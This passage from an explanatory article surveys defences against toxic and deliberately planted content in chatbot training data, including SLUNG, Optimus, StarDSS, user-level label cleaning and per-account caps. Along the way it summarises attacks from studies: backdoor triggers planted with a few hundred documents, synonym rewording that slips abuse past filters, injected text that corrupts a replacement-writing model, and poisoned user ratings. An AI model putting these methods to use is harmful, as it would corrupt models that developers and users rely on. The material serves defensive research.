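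Suppose ten of a hundred replies to the burned dinner are insults, and the classifier catches nine of them. The "good" marker then comes before 90 kind replies and one insult. A model that matches its data perfectly will give an insult about 1% of the time after the "good" marker, instead of 10%.

In Korbak and colleagues' experiment, labelling reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale of 0 to 1. Deleting toxic documents was the next best method on average, but it weakened performance on language tests, which labelling hardly affected. Labelling worked much better when used throughout pretraining than when introduced for only the last half or tenth of it. The models had only 124 million parameters. When another model searched for prompts that would make them produce toxic text, their toxicity kept rising through all ten rounds of the search.

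Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, object that a model trained with such markers still learns to write abuse, which someone with access to its weights could bring out. Their method, SLUNG, changes the training loss for tokens that a classifier considers risky:

loss = −(sum of log P(token | earlier text) over ordinary tokens) − (sum of f(token) over risky tokens)

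In the masked version, f is 0, so the model is not trained to predict risky tokens. In the unlikelihood version, f is log(1 − P(token | earlier text)), which penalises the model for giving them high probability. The penalty is about 0.69 if the model gives an insult a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.01 if the probability is 0.01.

In the sentence "'You pathetic idiot,' he wrote, and the moderator deleted the comment," masking means the model isn't trained to produce "pathetic idiot". Those words are still in the context it uses to predict "moderator deleted", so learning what the insult means can help it make that prediction.

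Wang and colleagues took an almost finished OLMo model with 1 billion parameters and continued its pretraining on about 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. Compared with ordinary training on the same documents, both versions of SLUNG made the model better at recognising toxic comments and made its own text much less toxic. The model that saw no Reddit text wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising toxicity.

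The unlikelihood version made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text than the masked version did. Penalising a forum's abuse can therefore also suppress its ordinary language, which might be a problem for minority dialects. The masked version also worked better with larger amounts of toxic text, so it seems safer. The study did not pretrain a model from scratch with SLUNG or test whether models trained this way resist deliberate attempts to draw out abuse.

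### When some of the toxic text was planted

Li, Korbak, Wang and their colleagues all used toxic text that people had written for other people. None of them tested a backdoor, so we can only infer how their methods would handle one.

The share of ordinary toxic text that is safe to keep is a poor guide to how much planted text is safe. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the toxic 10% of the data was about 2 billion tokens of abuse in many contexts. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor that produced gibberish. So few documents would hardly change how a model represents toxicity in general, but could be enough to teach it what to write after a trigger.

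Steering might still help if a trigger causes insults by activating the model's ordinary representation of toxicity. Pushing the model's activity away from toxicity should then weaken the insults, whatever the trigger is. But a push that suits ordinary text might be too weak to overcome the link between trigger and insult, and steering may not affect toxic agreement if the examples used to find the direction contain only open abuse. Attackers may also target those examples. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) studies deliberate corruption of steering data and offers countermeasures that reduce its effect in most settings.

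The other methods rely on a classifier, and the way they work suggests the following outcomes for planted insults.

| Method | If the classifier catches the insult | If it misses the insult |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The model never sees it | The model learns to write it |
| "Good" and "bad" markers | The model learns to write it after the "bad" marker | The model learns to write it after the "good" marker |
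| Masked SLUNG | The model reads it but doesn't practise writing it | The model learns to write it |

Classifier errors matter more with a backdoor, because the training data has no kind replies after the trigger word to offset the planted insults. If an attacker plants 250 insults after a rare word and the classifier catches 90% of them, the other 25 get the "good" marker. Twenty-five examples may be too few to create a backdoor, but an attacker who can test wordings against the same classifier could make it miss far more.

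Filters that check only how well a text reads won't reliably keep out planted material. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that published poisoning attacks pass the filters for web datasets about as often as clean text. It also reports that a set of 443 million FineWeb documents included a page from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages. FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence. The page contained nonsense rather than abuse, but it got through because the filters didn't check its content or origin.

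Developers who want to keep toxic text should therefore choose it by source. Li and colleagues' 4chan posts came from an archive that researchers published in 2020, when few people were writing abuse for language models to learn. A fixed archive is much less likely to contain a backdoor than new posts from a forum that anyone can join. Developers can label the whole archive as toxic without relying on a classifier to catch each insult. They can still filter toxic text of unknown origin out of the rest of the data.

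## Repairing a conversation dataset during fine-tuning

A company that builds a chatbot from forum threads or customer messages can't be sure that screening found every toxic reply, or that nobody planted the ones it missed. But it can still change what the chatbot learns from those conversations. The easiest repair is to delete the message-reply pairs that a classifier flags as toxic. With more effort, the company can label replies as safe or unsafe, continue training on safe conversations, replace toxic replies with good ones, or add preference training.

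### Deleting flagged pairs

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tried two ways of filtering the Reddit conversations they used to pretrain small chatbots. One removed every message-reply pair in which a classifier flagged either part, leaving 70% of the data. The other removed everything written by users with more than 12% of their posts flagged, leaving 30%.

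They then gave the chatbots messages from Reddit and ran a toxicity classifier on the replies. It flagged 15.9% of replies with no deletion, 11.1% after deletion by author and 5.8% after deletion by pair. Deleting by author discarded more text but removed less toxicity, because many usually civil people were occasionally abusive. Deleting by author might work better against an attacker who posts from a few accounts.

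Deletion also leaves a chatbot without examples of how to answer abuse. Xu and colleagues noticed that their chatbots often copied a user's wording, so a chatbot trained without such examples might repeat an insult.

### Safety labels and safe conversations

Control codes label each reply as "safe" or "unsafe", much like the "good" and "bad" markers that Korbak's team used in pretraining. The developer then asks for "safe" replies once the chatbot is running.

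In Xu and colleagues' small chatbots, the classifier flagged 16.1% of replies generated with no code, 6.1% with the "safe" code and 74.4% with the "unsafe" code. The codes had much less effect when the researchers added them by fine-tuning a finished 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot model, reducing the flagged share only from 10.0% to 8.0%.

Continued training on polite conversations has a similar weakness. It reduced this BlenderBot's flagged replies to Reddit messages from 19.3% to 10.0%, but it did not improve replies in conversations where people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Human judges found 55.0% of those replies acceptable, compared with 57.2% before the polite training.

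Baheti and colleagues compared the two methods on DialoGPT. They used classifiers to label Reddit replies as offensive or safe, and as agreeing with the previous comment or neutral towards it. For each experiment they kept about 250,000 replies with high-confidence labels. The table shows automatic judgments of the resulting models' replies to 500 offensive threads.

| Further training | Offensive replies | Replies that agree |
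|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.8% |
| Safe replies only | 16.0% | 18.4% |
| Safe and neutral replies only | 18.2% | 9.0% |
| Control code for safe | 29.6% | 22.4% |
| Control codes for safe and neutral | 20.6% | 11.4% |

Training on safe replies alone nearly halved offensive replies but made the chatbot agree with offensive comments more often. A developer who selects replies only for safety may also select for agreement, as with Blender's polite conversations.

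The automatic judgments were too favourable. People judged replies to 250 of these threads and found that training on safe and neutral replies had reduced agreement only from 21.2% to 17.2%, and offensive replies only from 26.0% to 18.4%. The chatbot with both control codes was hardly better overall than the original, with 21.6% agreement and 22.8% offensive replies.

Control codes look even less promising against planted abuse. *TuneShield* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the Optimus paper, left them out of its comparisons because Weeks's team had found them ineffective against planted abuse. One likely reason is that any planted insult the classifier misses gets the "safe" code.

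### Replacing toxic replies

Xu and colleagues also tried keeping the toxic messages and changing the replies. Whenever the classifier flagged the last message or the reply, they replaced the reply with a suggestion to talk about something else, such as paddleboarding. Training BlenderBot on these examples reduced the flagged share of its replies to Reddit messages from 10.0% to 0.9%. When a user wrote that women belong in the home, the original BlenderBot answered "They sure do", while the retrained one suggested talking about Piccadilly Circus.

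The retrained chatbot changed the subject after only 0.2% of messages from friendly conversations but after 66.1% of Reddit messages, which would make it tiresome on a forum. Judges found 75.6% of its replies to provocation acceptable, up from 55.0%. The original chatbot did better, at 87.2%, when a separate classifier checked messages and replies as it ran.

A chatbot taught to change the subject can easily lose this behavior in later training. When the researchers taught this to a smaller chatbot during pretraining, the classifier flagged only 0.05% of its replies. The rate rose to 13.2% after they fine-tuned it on polite conversations, but fell to 0.2% when they included enough examples of changing the subject in the fine-tuning data. Developers should therefore include replacement replies in the last dataset the chatbot trains on.

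### Optimus, step by step

Optimus, the method that Cheruvu and colleagues published in its final form in 2026, combines replacement with preference training. It has four steps:

1. A toxicity classifier flags suspicious context-response pairs.
2. A new reply replaces the one in each flagged pair.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the repaired dataset.
4. Preference training makes the new replies more probable and the original toxic ones less so.

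The new reply can be a stock sentence beginning "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", which the researchers borrowed from Xu's team. A safety-trained language model can instead write a reply to fit the conversation. It receives the context without the toxic reply, along with instructions to be empathetic and non-judgemental.

In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on 40,000 pairs. In 12,000 of them (30%), the replies contained insults, threats or hate speech. The rest came from friendly PersonaChat conversations. The toxic pairs came from existing collections of Reddit comments and chatbot conversations, so the test is relevant to both unintended and planted abuse. The table shows the response toxicity rate for 1,000 toxic contexts before any preference training.

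| Training data | Toxic replies |
|---|---|
| Friendly conversations only | 8.8% |
| With the toxic pairs | 50.8% |
| Flagged pairs deleted | 28.2% |
| Flagged replies replaced with ones written for the context | 7.1% |
| Flagged replies replaced with the stock reply | 0.9% |

The classifier's average error rates help explain why deletion did so little. With a recall of about 86%, it would miss roughly 1,700 of the 12,000 toxic pairs. Deletion would then cut the toxic share of the data from 30% to about 6%, yet toxic replies fell by less than half.

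Hardly any of the remaining friendly pairs contain a reply to abuse, so they do little to offset the toxic pairs the classifier missed. When a message in the remaining data resembles the toxic test inputs, its reply is still nearly always toxic.

Replacement changes this balance because the dataset now has about 10,300 calm replies to the kinds of message that drew abuse, alongside the 1,700 toxic ones. A model that reproduced these proportions exactly would still reply toxically to such messages about 14% of the time. The measured rates were lower, perhaps partly because the judge missed some toxic replies. Repetition of the stock reply probably also lowered them, since the model was trained on the same sentence about 10,000 times, while the missed insults varied.

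Both repaired chatbots also did better than the one trained only on friendly conversations, which had no practice in answering abuse.

The stock reply has a low toxicity rate, but it isn't necessarily the better choice. The judge scores only toxicity, and "I'm not sure what to say" is a poor answer to someone who mentions suicide. Users may also find it dull. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, people preferred the original BlenderBot 60% to 40% over one that had learned this sentence, but had no clear preference between the original and the chatbot that changed the subject.

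### How the preference training works

Fine-tuning on a repaired dataset makes the new replies more probable, but it doesn't directly push down the toxic ones. Cheruvu and colleagues do this with direct preference optimization, or DPO. For each flagged pair, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

log σ( β × log [π(g | x) ÷ π₀(g | x)] − β × log [π(t | x) ÷ π₀(t | x)] )

The context is x, the good replacement is g and the original toxic reply is t. The chatbot currently gives a reply with probability π, and a frozen copy from before preference training gives it with probability π₀. The first logarithm inside the brackets measures how much more probable the good reply has become, and the second does the same for the toxic reply. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1.

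In the burned dinner example, the good reply is "Never mind, order pizza" and the toxic one is "You are hopeless". At the start, both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0, so the quantity is log 0.5, or about −0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and cuts that of the toxic reply to a quarter, the logarithms become 0.69 and −1.39, a difference of 2.08. With β at 0.3, the value used in the main experiments, the quantity rises to about −0.43.

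The setting β controls how far the chatbot moves from the frozen copy. With β at 0.1, the same changes would raise the quantity only to −0.59, so training has to change the probabilities more to get the same gain. In one test, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced toxic replies from 10.9% to 7.5% but raised perplexity, which measures how badly a chatbot predicts real replies, from 5.86 to 6.05.

Preference training reduced Llama 2's rate from 7.1% to 1.2% with replies written for the context, and from 0.9% to 0.2% with the stock reply. The formula leaves out the pairs that the classifier missed, but the researchers think the method still helps with them because the model learns a general preference for one kind of reply over another.

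Preference training is not a substitute for replacement. In a second test, on toxicity that depends more on context, 30.87% of replies were still toxic after deletion followed by preference training, compared with 3.2% after the full method.

### When the classifier is weak

The second test used 22,000 pairs. In 10% of them, the reply agreed with a toxic remark, expressed a biased opinion or ignored a user's distress. The researchers repeated both tests with OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, which miss far more toxic pairs than the Llama 2 classifier does. The table shows the rates of toxic replies when the new replies were written for the context.

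| Toxic pairs and classifier | Deletion | Replacement | Replacement and preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, threats and hate speech: Llama 2 | 28.2% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI's service | 38.0% | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| Perspective | 29.0% | 14.9% | 6.2% |
| Agreement, bias and ignored distress: Llama 2 | 44.1% | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's service | 53.0% | 19.5% | 9.7% |
| Perspective | 51.7% | 16.9% | 7.7% |

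In the second test, 59.6% of the chatbot's replies were toxic with no repair, compared with 13.1% after training only on friendly conversations. With the weaker classifiers, replacement alone never reduced the rate to the friendly-only level. Preference training reached that level in every case except with OpenAI's service on the insults.

OpenAI's service caught slightly more of those insults than Perspective did, but the chatbot repaired with it was more toxic. A repaired chatbot's toxicity evidently depends on which replies the classifier misses as well as how many.

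The worst failures came in conversations about a user's distress, where Perspective had missed most of the toxic replies. Replacement using Perspective left 31.8% of replies in these conversations toxic, and preference training reduced that only to 19.0%.

To test how Optimus performs with a weak classifier, the researchers reduced the classifier's recall to 15% for one kind of toxicity at a time. The overall rate was 13.6% when the classifier missed most biased opinions, 9.8% when it missed most ignored distress, and 46% when it missed most toxic agreement. Their conclusion that Optimus tolerates extreme bias in a classifier is fair for the first two kinds. But for toxic agreement, the most common kind in the data, Optimus lowered the rate by less than a third of the difference between no repair and the friendly-only level.

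### Cost and limits

The full method is practical for a dataset of this size. On two Nvidia A100 processors, classifying the 22,000 pairs took 0.38 hours, writing 2,200 new replies took 1.25 hours, and fine-tuning with preference training took 2.49 hours. Ordinary fine-tuning took 1.22 hours, so the repair more than tripled the computing time. Using the stock reply would save the 1.25 hours spent writing new ones.

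The repair also made Llama 2 somewhat worse at predicting friendly replies. In the main test, perplexity was 4.27 after training on friendly conversations only, 5.31 with the toxic pairs and 6.22 after the full repair with replies written for the context. However, an automatic measure of how well replies fit their contexts improved slightly.

The judge had a recall of only about 60% on its own test data. If it had the same recall here and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 47% after deletion, rather than 28.2%, and about 12% after replacement, rather than 7.1%. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact rates.

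A current chatbot may resist abuse better than Llama 2 before any repair. But a current model could also write better replacement replies, so the method doesn't depend on Llama 2.

### Backdoors and attackers who know the method

Replacing toxic replies instead of deleting them also gives the model examples of calm replies to a backdoor's trigger. If an attacker plants 250 insults after a rare word and the classifier catches 200, deletion leaves only the 50 missed insults as replies to that word. Replacement adds 200 calm replies to those 50 insults, so a model that matched the data perfectly would insult users 20% of the time after the word.

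Cheruvu and colleagues tested Optimus against a backdoor in DD-BART, the small chatbot from Weeks's experiments. The attacker had disguised the planted abuse to evade filters. The trigger produced toxic replies 62.18% of the time without a defence, 15.56% with a filter and 0.04% with Optimus. This is encouraging, but they did not repeat the test on Llama 2. If a classifier missed every planted insult, the repaired dataset would contain no calm replies after the trigger, and it is unclear whether preference training on other insults would help.

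The researchers also tried to defeat the method on Llama 2 by adding text to toxic pairs to mislead the classifier. This cut the classifier's recall by 52%, but still only 7.9% of the repaired chatbot's replies were toxic, compared with 47.3% without a repair.

An attack on the model that writes the new replies did more damage. Text hidden in the contexts made the model write toxic replacements for 10.54% of them. The repaired chatbot's rate of toxic replies was then 17.3%, above the friendly-only level of 13.1%. Stock replies are immune to this attack because no model writes them. A developer who prefers tailored replies can run the classifier on them before training.

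### StarDSS and newer defences

StarDSS, which Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, changes what the model learns from each part of a reply. A guard model reads the reply a few words at a time and estimates the probability, s, that it is safe so far. The training loss for each token is:

loss = s × (−log P(token)) + (1 − s) × λ × (distance from the original model)

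When s is close to 1, the model learns to copy the token as usual. When s is close to 0, training instead keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original, safety-trained model, with a strength set by λ. This lets the model learn from the harmless part of a reply that turns abusive.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model on entirely harmful examples and tested it with harmful requests. Only 3.3% of its responses were safe with no defence, compared with 79.2% after deletion and 89.4% with StarDSS. With a guard model that missed 18% of the harmful examples instead of 3%, the share of safe responses fell to 56.4% for deletion, but fell by less than four percentage points for StarDSS.

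StarDSS barely reduced toxic replies in Cheruvu and colleagues' test on toxic agreement, bias and ignored distress. The chatbot's replies were toxic 54.3% of the time, compared with 59.6% with no repair. One of the three training runs failed, and the others left the chatbot very poor at predicting ordinary replies. The researchers blame the guard model, which had trouble recognising this kind of toxicity. They used StarDSS's recommended settings, so tuning it for conversations might improve the results. Still, the method has no good reply to teach when the guard model mistakes a toxic reply for a safe one.

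Several newer defences aim mainly to keep models refusing harmful requests after customers fine-tune them. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) strengthens the model before fine-tuning, partly because filtering can't prevent damage from examples that aren't openly harmful. *Antibody* (2026) adds protection before and during fine-tuning. *Surgery* (2026) is among the methods that act during fine-tuning, which either limit how far the model moves from its original behaviour or filter out harmful data.

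The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Self-Degraded Defense, a method closer to replacement that pairs harmful requests with harmless, high-quality replies. A defence that preserves refusals won't necessarily stop a chatbot from agreeing with a racist remark, so a developer would need to test any of these methods on conversations too.

### Choosing a repair when the source is unknown

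Replacing toxic replies and then applying preference training is the best-supported repair for a dataset that may contain unintended or planted toxicity. This changes what the chatbot learns to say after a message, so it can work whether the original reply came from an angry forum user or an attacker. The evidence is strongest for insults and toxic agreement that the classifier can mostly find, and weaker for backdoors.

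Deletion may be enough for toxic replies to harmless messages, because the dataset usually has many friendly replies to similar messages. It is a poor choice for toxic replies to abuse, hateful opinions or distress, because good examples are scarce. Control codes and training on safe conversations did too little in the early tests to be the main defence against either unintended bias or deliberately planted content.

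A developer can also add good answers from a trusted source to messages expressing abuse or distress, without first finding the toxic replies. Peng and colleagues trained a model on nine parts maths problems, one part harmful examples and one part safe examples. Without any filtering, 89.5% of the model's responses to harmful requests were safe. With SEAL, which used the safe examples only to choose which of the other data to keep, 15.8% were safe. The tests did not measure insults, but they also support teaching good answers over relying on deletion.

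## Protecting a chatbot that keeps learning from its users

When a chatbot trains on its own conversations, both unintended and planted toxicity enter the training data through users' messages. Some users are rude and a few try to corrupt the chatbot, but most do neither. The developer can clean each batch of conversations like any other fine-tuning dataset. It also knows which account sent each message and can decide whether to release each new version.

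Companies can train a chatbot on users' messages, treating them as example replies, or on users' ratings of the chatbot's replies. Weeks and colleagues (2023) cited OpenAI's statement that it updated ChatGPT's model on users' conversations, and described Replika as training on conversations too. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues write in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) that providers periodically update their models with ratings from ordinary users as well as from paid workers.

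A chatbot that learned during its conversations, as Tay may have done, could repeat one user's insult to strangers before anyone had checked it. Training in batches gives the developer time to check conversations before the chatbot learns from them. Meta planned to train its public chatbot in batches and never update it live, according to *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022).

### What Meta learned from BlenderBot 3

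Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. People could mark each reply with a thumbs up or down and give a reason for disliking it. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that users flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate in 70,000 conversations over the first few days.

User reports greatly understate how often a chatbot replies inappropriately. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. Users had flagged 0.10% of the chatbot's replies as inappropriate, but paid raters who read a sample judged 1.1% to be inappropriate.

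The researchers called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter of the conversations met this definition. The table shows the share of messages that the paid raters judged inappropriate.

| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' messages | 4.8% | 23.0% | 10.3% |
| The chatbot's replies | 0.59% | 2.4% | 1.1% |

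Users were about nine times as likely as the chatbot to write something inappropriate. About a third of the inappropriate user messages came from standard conversations, so discarding every adversarial conversation would still leave those messages in.

Xu and colleagues then compared ways of training a version with 3 billion parameters on this material. They scored the results with a reward model, a program that predicts whether raters would call a reply good. Adding all the users' messages as example replies lowered the share of good replies from 82.9% to 79.0%. Training the chatbot on its own past replies, which the reward model had labelled as good or bad, raised the share to 90.4%. This second result is probably inflated, because the same reward model supplied the training labels and scored the results. Even so, the first result is a reason not to train a chatbot to copy users indiscriminately.

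Learning from these labels did not make the chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers suspect that the labels reflected too many qualities besides safety, and that some replies labelled good were unsafe. Replacing unsafe replies with requests to change the subject raised the share to 99.4%, but the chatbot then changed the subject too often. Teaching it not to do so in safe conversations fixed this problem, and 99.6% of its replies were safe.

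For the full-size chatbot, the researchers also discarded well-rated replies from conversations with users who had written unsafe messages. Paid raters judged 0.4% of the new version's replies inappropriate, down from 1.3% for the old one. This suggests that training on data from hostile users does not have to make a chatbot worse, though the size of the improvement is uncertain because the sample covered only 213 conversations.

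### Judging messages and judging users

A developer can judge each message separately or look at a user's whole record. Ju and colleagues compared these approaches on a small task in which users wrote messages and labelled them safe or unsafe, and a classifier learned from the labels. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user. Half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

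To check the labels, the researchers split the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others. They could then remove single messages whose labels disagreed with the prediction, or every message from users whose labels disagreed too often. The combined method removed all messages from the worst users and then the suspicious messages from everyone else.

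The table shows the final classifier's error rate on correctly labelled messages. With no trolls, it was 4%. The last column shows what the error rate would be if the developer knew which labels were wrong.

| Behaviour of the trolls | No cleaning | Single messages removed | Whole users removed | Combined | Perfect cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly give the wrong label | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
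| The same, with messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Label everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Label carelessly | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Write only subtle abuse and label it safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Removing whole users did worse than expected because trolls also gave some correct labels, which the classifier lost. The combined method was the best or joint best of these against every kind of troll except the last. Against the ordinary trolls, it found 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of what it removed was bad. A service with plenty of data can tolerate losing some good examples. When there were no trolls, the combined method raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

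Ju and colleagues also tried a gentler method that gives each message a trust score:

trust = α × f(this message) + (1 − α) × average f(the user's other messages)

Here f is the probability the classifier gives the user's label, and α sets how much the message itself counts. Suppose two users label the same dark joke safe, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.4. With α at 0.5, the joke scores 0.65 for the first user, whose other labels average 0.9, and 0.3 for the second, whose other labels average 0.2. A developer who requires a score of 0.5 would keep the first user's label and discard the second's. This method had an error rate of 15% against the ordinary trolls.

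None of the methods helped against trolls who wrote only subtle abuse and labelled it safe. They failed because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such abuse, so the classifier learned to treat it as safe and then rated honest users as unreliable. Dialogue-based learning resembles this case, because nobody labels their own insults and every message enters the data as an acceptable reply.

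Labels from people the developer trusts can supply the missing examples. Xu and colleagues trained reward models on BlenderBot 3's data. A model trained on 94,428 user ratings was 80.7% accurate, and removing unreliable users raised this only to 82.0%, while a model trained on about 23,000 labels from paid raters was 88.8% accurate. A trusted safety classifier can also make a user's record useful without any labels. Ju and colleagues tested this on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3 and identified poor messages more accurately when they combined the classifier's score for each message with its scores for the same user's other messages.

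### Filtering planted abuse

Weeks and colleagues tested several defences against their own attacks at an injection rate of 30%. Some filtered toxic pairs out of the training data, using either the team's own classifier or Perspective. Another used the classifier to label replies as toxic or clean. In the strictest defence, the classifier also checked 20 possible replies to each input and discarded the toxic ones.

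They then repeated the attacks with disguised toxic text. A program swapped words for synonyms until a publicly available classifier, different from the developer's filter, no longer classified the text as toxic, so the attacker needed no access to that filter. The table shows how often DD-BART gave toxic responses to toxic inputs after indiscriminate poisoning, and to inputs containing the trigger after a backdoor attack.

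| Defence | Indiscriminate, original abuse | Indiscriminate, disguised | Backdoor, original abuse | Backdoor, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.52% | 56.80% | 89.62% | 61.56% |
| Training data filtered | 5.86% | 36.72% | 0.02% | 46.56% |
| Training data filtered with Perspective | 10.86% | 31.00% | 0.72% | 38.70% |
| Replies labelled toxic or clean | 6.62% | 33.52% | 0.00% | 47.46% |
| Training data and replies filtered | 5.42% | 18.24% | 0.00% | 13.38% |

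The filters worked very well against the original abuse and much less well against the disguised version. The results for the original abuse are probably somewhat overstated, because the same classifier filtered the data and judged the chatbot's replies, so it would have missed the same kinds of insult both times. For the disguised attacks, the researchers retrained the judging classifier to recognise reworded abuse.

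Checking replies barely improved on the training filter for the original abuse, lowering the rate of toxic replies from 5.86% to 5.42%. If the classifier flagged all 20 possible replies, the system still sent the least toxic one, which probably accounts for most of the remaining toxic replies. Changing the subject, as BlenderBot 3 did when its filter flagged a reply, would have avoided this problem.

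The BlenderBot model that Weeks and colleagues tested was easier to protect. Filtering the training data reduced its toxic replies to toxic inputs from 40.06% to 2.22%, or to 15.84% when the abuse was disguised. With a disguised backdoor, the trigger worked 2.78% of the time after filtering, because only 16.5% of the disguised insults got past the filter. The researchers warn that better rewording could make this attack stronger.

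### Why a backdoor can be easier to break

A filter can prevent a backdoor even if it misses some of the planted insults, as long as it catches enough of them that the model doesn't learn to associate the trigger with abuse.

At an injection rate of 30%, the backdoor attack put about 7,200 insults into DD-BART's training data. Weeks and colleagues measured a recall of 96.7% for their filter. A filter that caught that share of the insults would leave about 240, as many as an unfiltered attack at a rate of 1%, where the trigger had almost no effect.

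Indiscriminate poisoning at 30% planted up to 18,000 insults, so the same filter would leave about 600, again equivalent to an unfiltered attack at 1%. But an attack of that size was enough to make DD-BART reply toxically to almost 10% of toxic inputs when the insults came from the same source, because the training data had few calm replies to abuse that could offset them.

This advantage disappears when the filter misses too much. When the abuse was disguised and the training data was filtered, the backdoored chatbot gave toxic replies to 46.56% of inputs containing the trigger, while the indiscriminate attack produced toxic replies to 36.72% of toxic inputs. The backdoor was also much harder to notice, since the chatbot replied toxically to only 0.36% of harmless inputs without the trigger. In a test by Cheruvu and colleagues, replacing flagged replies worked much better against a disguised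 backdoor than deleting them.

### Poisoning through ratings

People who cannot write a chatbot's training examples may still be able to influence it by rating its replies. Hillel and colleagues simulated a user who prompts a model to sometimes make a false statement and approves the statement whenever it appears. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mix of these ratings and ordinary ones.

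Before the attack, the model chose false financial news over the truth in 34% of multiple-choice questions. After training on 100 poisoned ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so in about 73%. Adding more ordinary ratings barely weakened the effect, so the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share.

The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. In a preliminary test, half of 10,000 ratings had to be poisoned before false statements appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits were easier to introduce, appearing in 60% of answers after 200 of 2,000 ratings were poisoned. The researchers suggest that ratings can strengthen an existing behaviour more easily than they can teach a new one. If so, models may be especially easy to train to agree with toxic messages, because they already tend to agree with users, but the study did not test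 toxic replies.

Even when nobody is attacking the chatbot, users' sincere ratings can reward prejudice, as upvotes on a forum can. A thumbs up from a prejudiced user looks the same as one from somebody who wants to corrupt the chatbot.

Estimates of how much poisoned data an attack needs vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which 0.5% of poisoned preference data planted a backdoor, and others that manipulated a model by reversing 0.3% of the preferences. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need many of them. These are different attacks, and neither paper's results give developers a safe limit.

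*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that research on unreliable preferences usually deals with random mistakes, whereas an attacker can choose which comparisons to corrupt. The *Robust Direct Preference Optimization* paper proposes training that withstands a limited number of deliberately reversed preferences. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) works on guarantees against an attacker who adapts while the model is learning, and tests them on a simple reward model. A guarantee that covers a fixed number of false ratings, such as 100, is of little use if one person can submit 1,000.

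### A routine for each release

The developer should hold back new conversations for a few weeks before training on them. In that time, user reports and moderators will identify some abusive accounts, and the developer can look for groups of new accounts that use the same odd word. The delay makes the chatbot slower to learn about recent events, which matters little for a companion app but more for a chatbot that discusses the news.

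A cap on each account's contribution then limits what any remaining attackers can do. Suppose a service collects 24,000 conversations in a month, 21,600 from honest users and 2,400 from an attacker with ten accounts. Each of the attacker's conversations contains five insults. If the developer keeps at most five conversations per account, chosen at random, at most 50 of the attacker's remain. The cap also removes 1,600 conversations by the most active honest users.

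| | No cap | At most five conversations per account |
|---|---|---|
| Honest conversations | 21,600 | 20,000 |
| Poisoned conversations | 2,400 | 50 |
| Injection rate (share of conversations) | 10% | 0.25% |
| Planted insults | 12,000 | 250 |

The attacker would need 41 accounts to get back to an injection rate of 1%, at which Weeks and colleagues already saw toxic replies to abusive inputs, and 445 to get back to 10%. The cap therefore works best if accounts take some effort to open, or if the developer excludes accounts that are only a few days old. Weeks and colleagues did not model accounts, so nobody has measured how well a cap would have stopped their attacks.

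The developer shouldn't raise the cap just because the service has grown. With ten times as many honest users, the 50 poisoned conversations would be a much smaller share of the data, but a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Ratings need a cap too. With a limit of five per account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit the 100 ratings that affected Hillel and colleagues' model.

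A cap on how much each user can contribute to the training data does little about unintended toxicity. If a thousand people each type one slur, all of the slurs stay in the data. The developer still has to screen the remaining conversations and replace the toxic replies.

After training, the old and new versions should answer the same fixed set of test inputs, including hostile ones, because a model can improve on new data while getting worse on older tests. When Xu and colleagues retrained BlenderBot 3's safety classifier on the chatbot's real conversations, its F1 score for unsafe messages rose from 51.4% to 98.4% on such conversations but fell from 86.2% to 78.7% on an older set of deliberately difficult messages.

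The fixed inputs won't contain a trigger that an attacker has just invented, so the developer should add test messages with words that have recently started to precede abuse. The developer should also compare each new version with the first approved version as well as the latest one. If every monthly update raised the rate of toxic replies by 0.1 percentage points, each increase might look like chance, but the total would be 1.2 points after a year. Ju and colleagues did not study repeated rounds of learning, and they list the possible build-up of errors as an open question.

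A small trial with real users is useful but can make a chatbot seem safer than it is. Before BlenderBot 3's launch, Meta attracted some users with advertisements and saw much less hostile behaviour than it did after the launch made the news.

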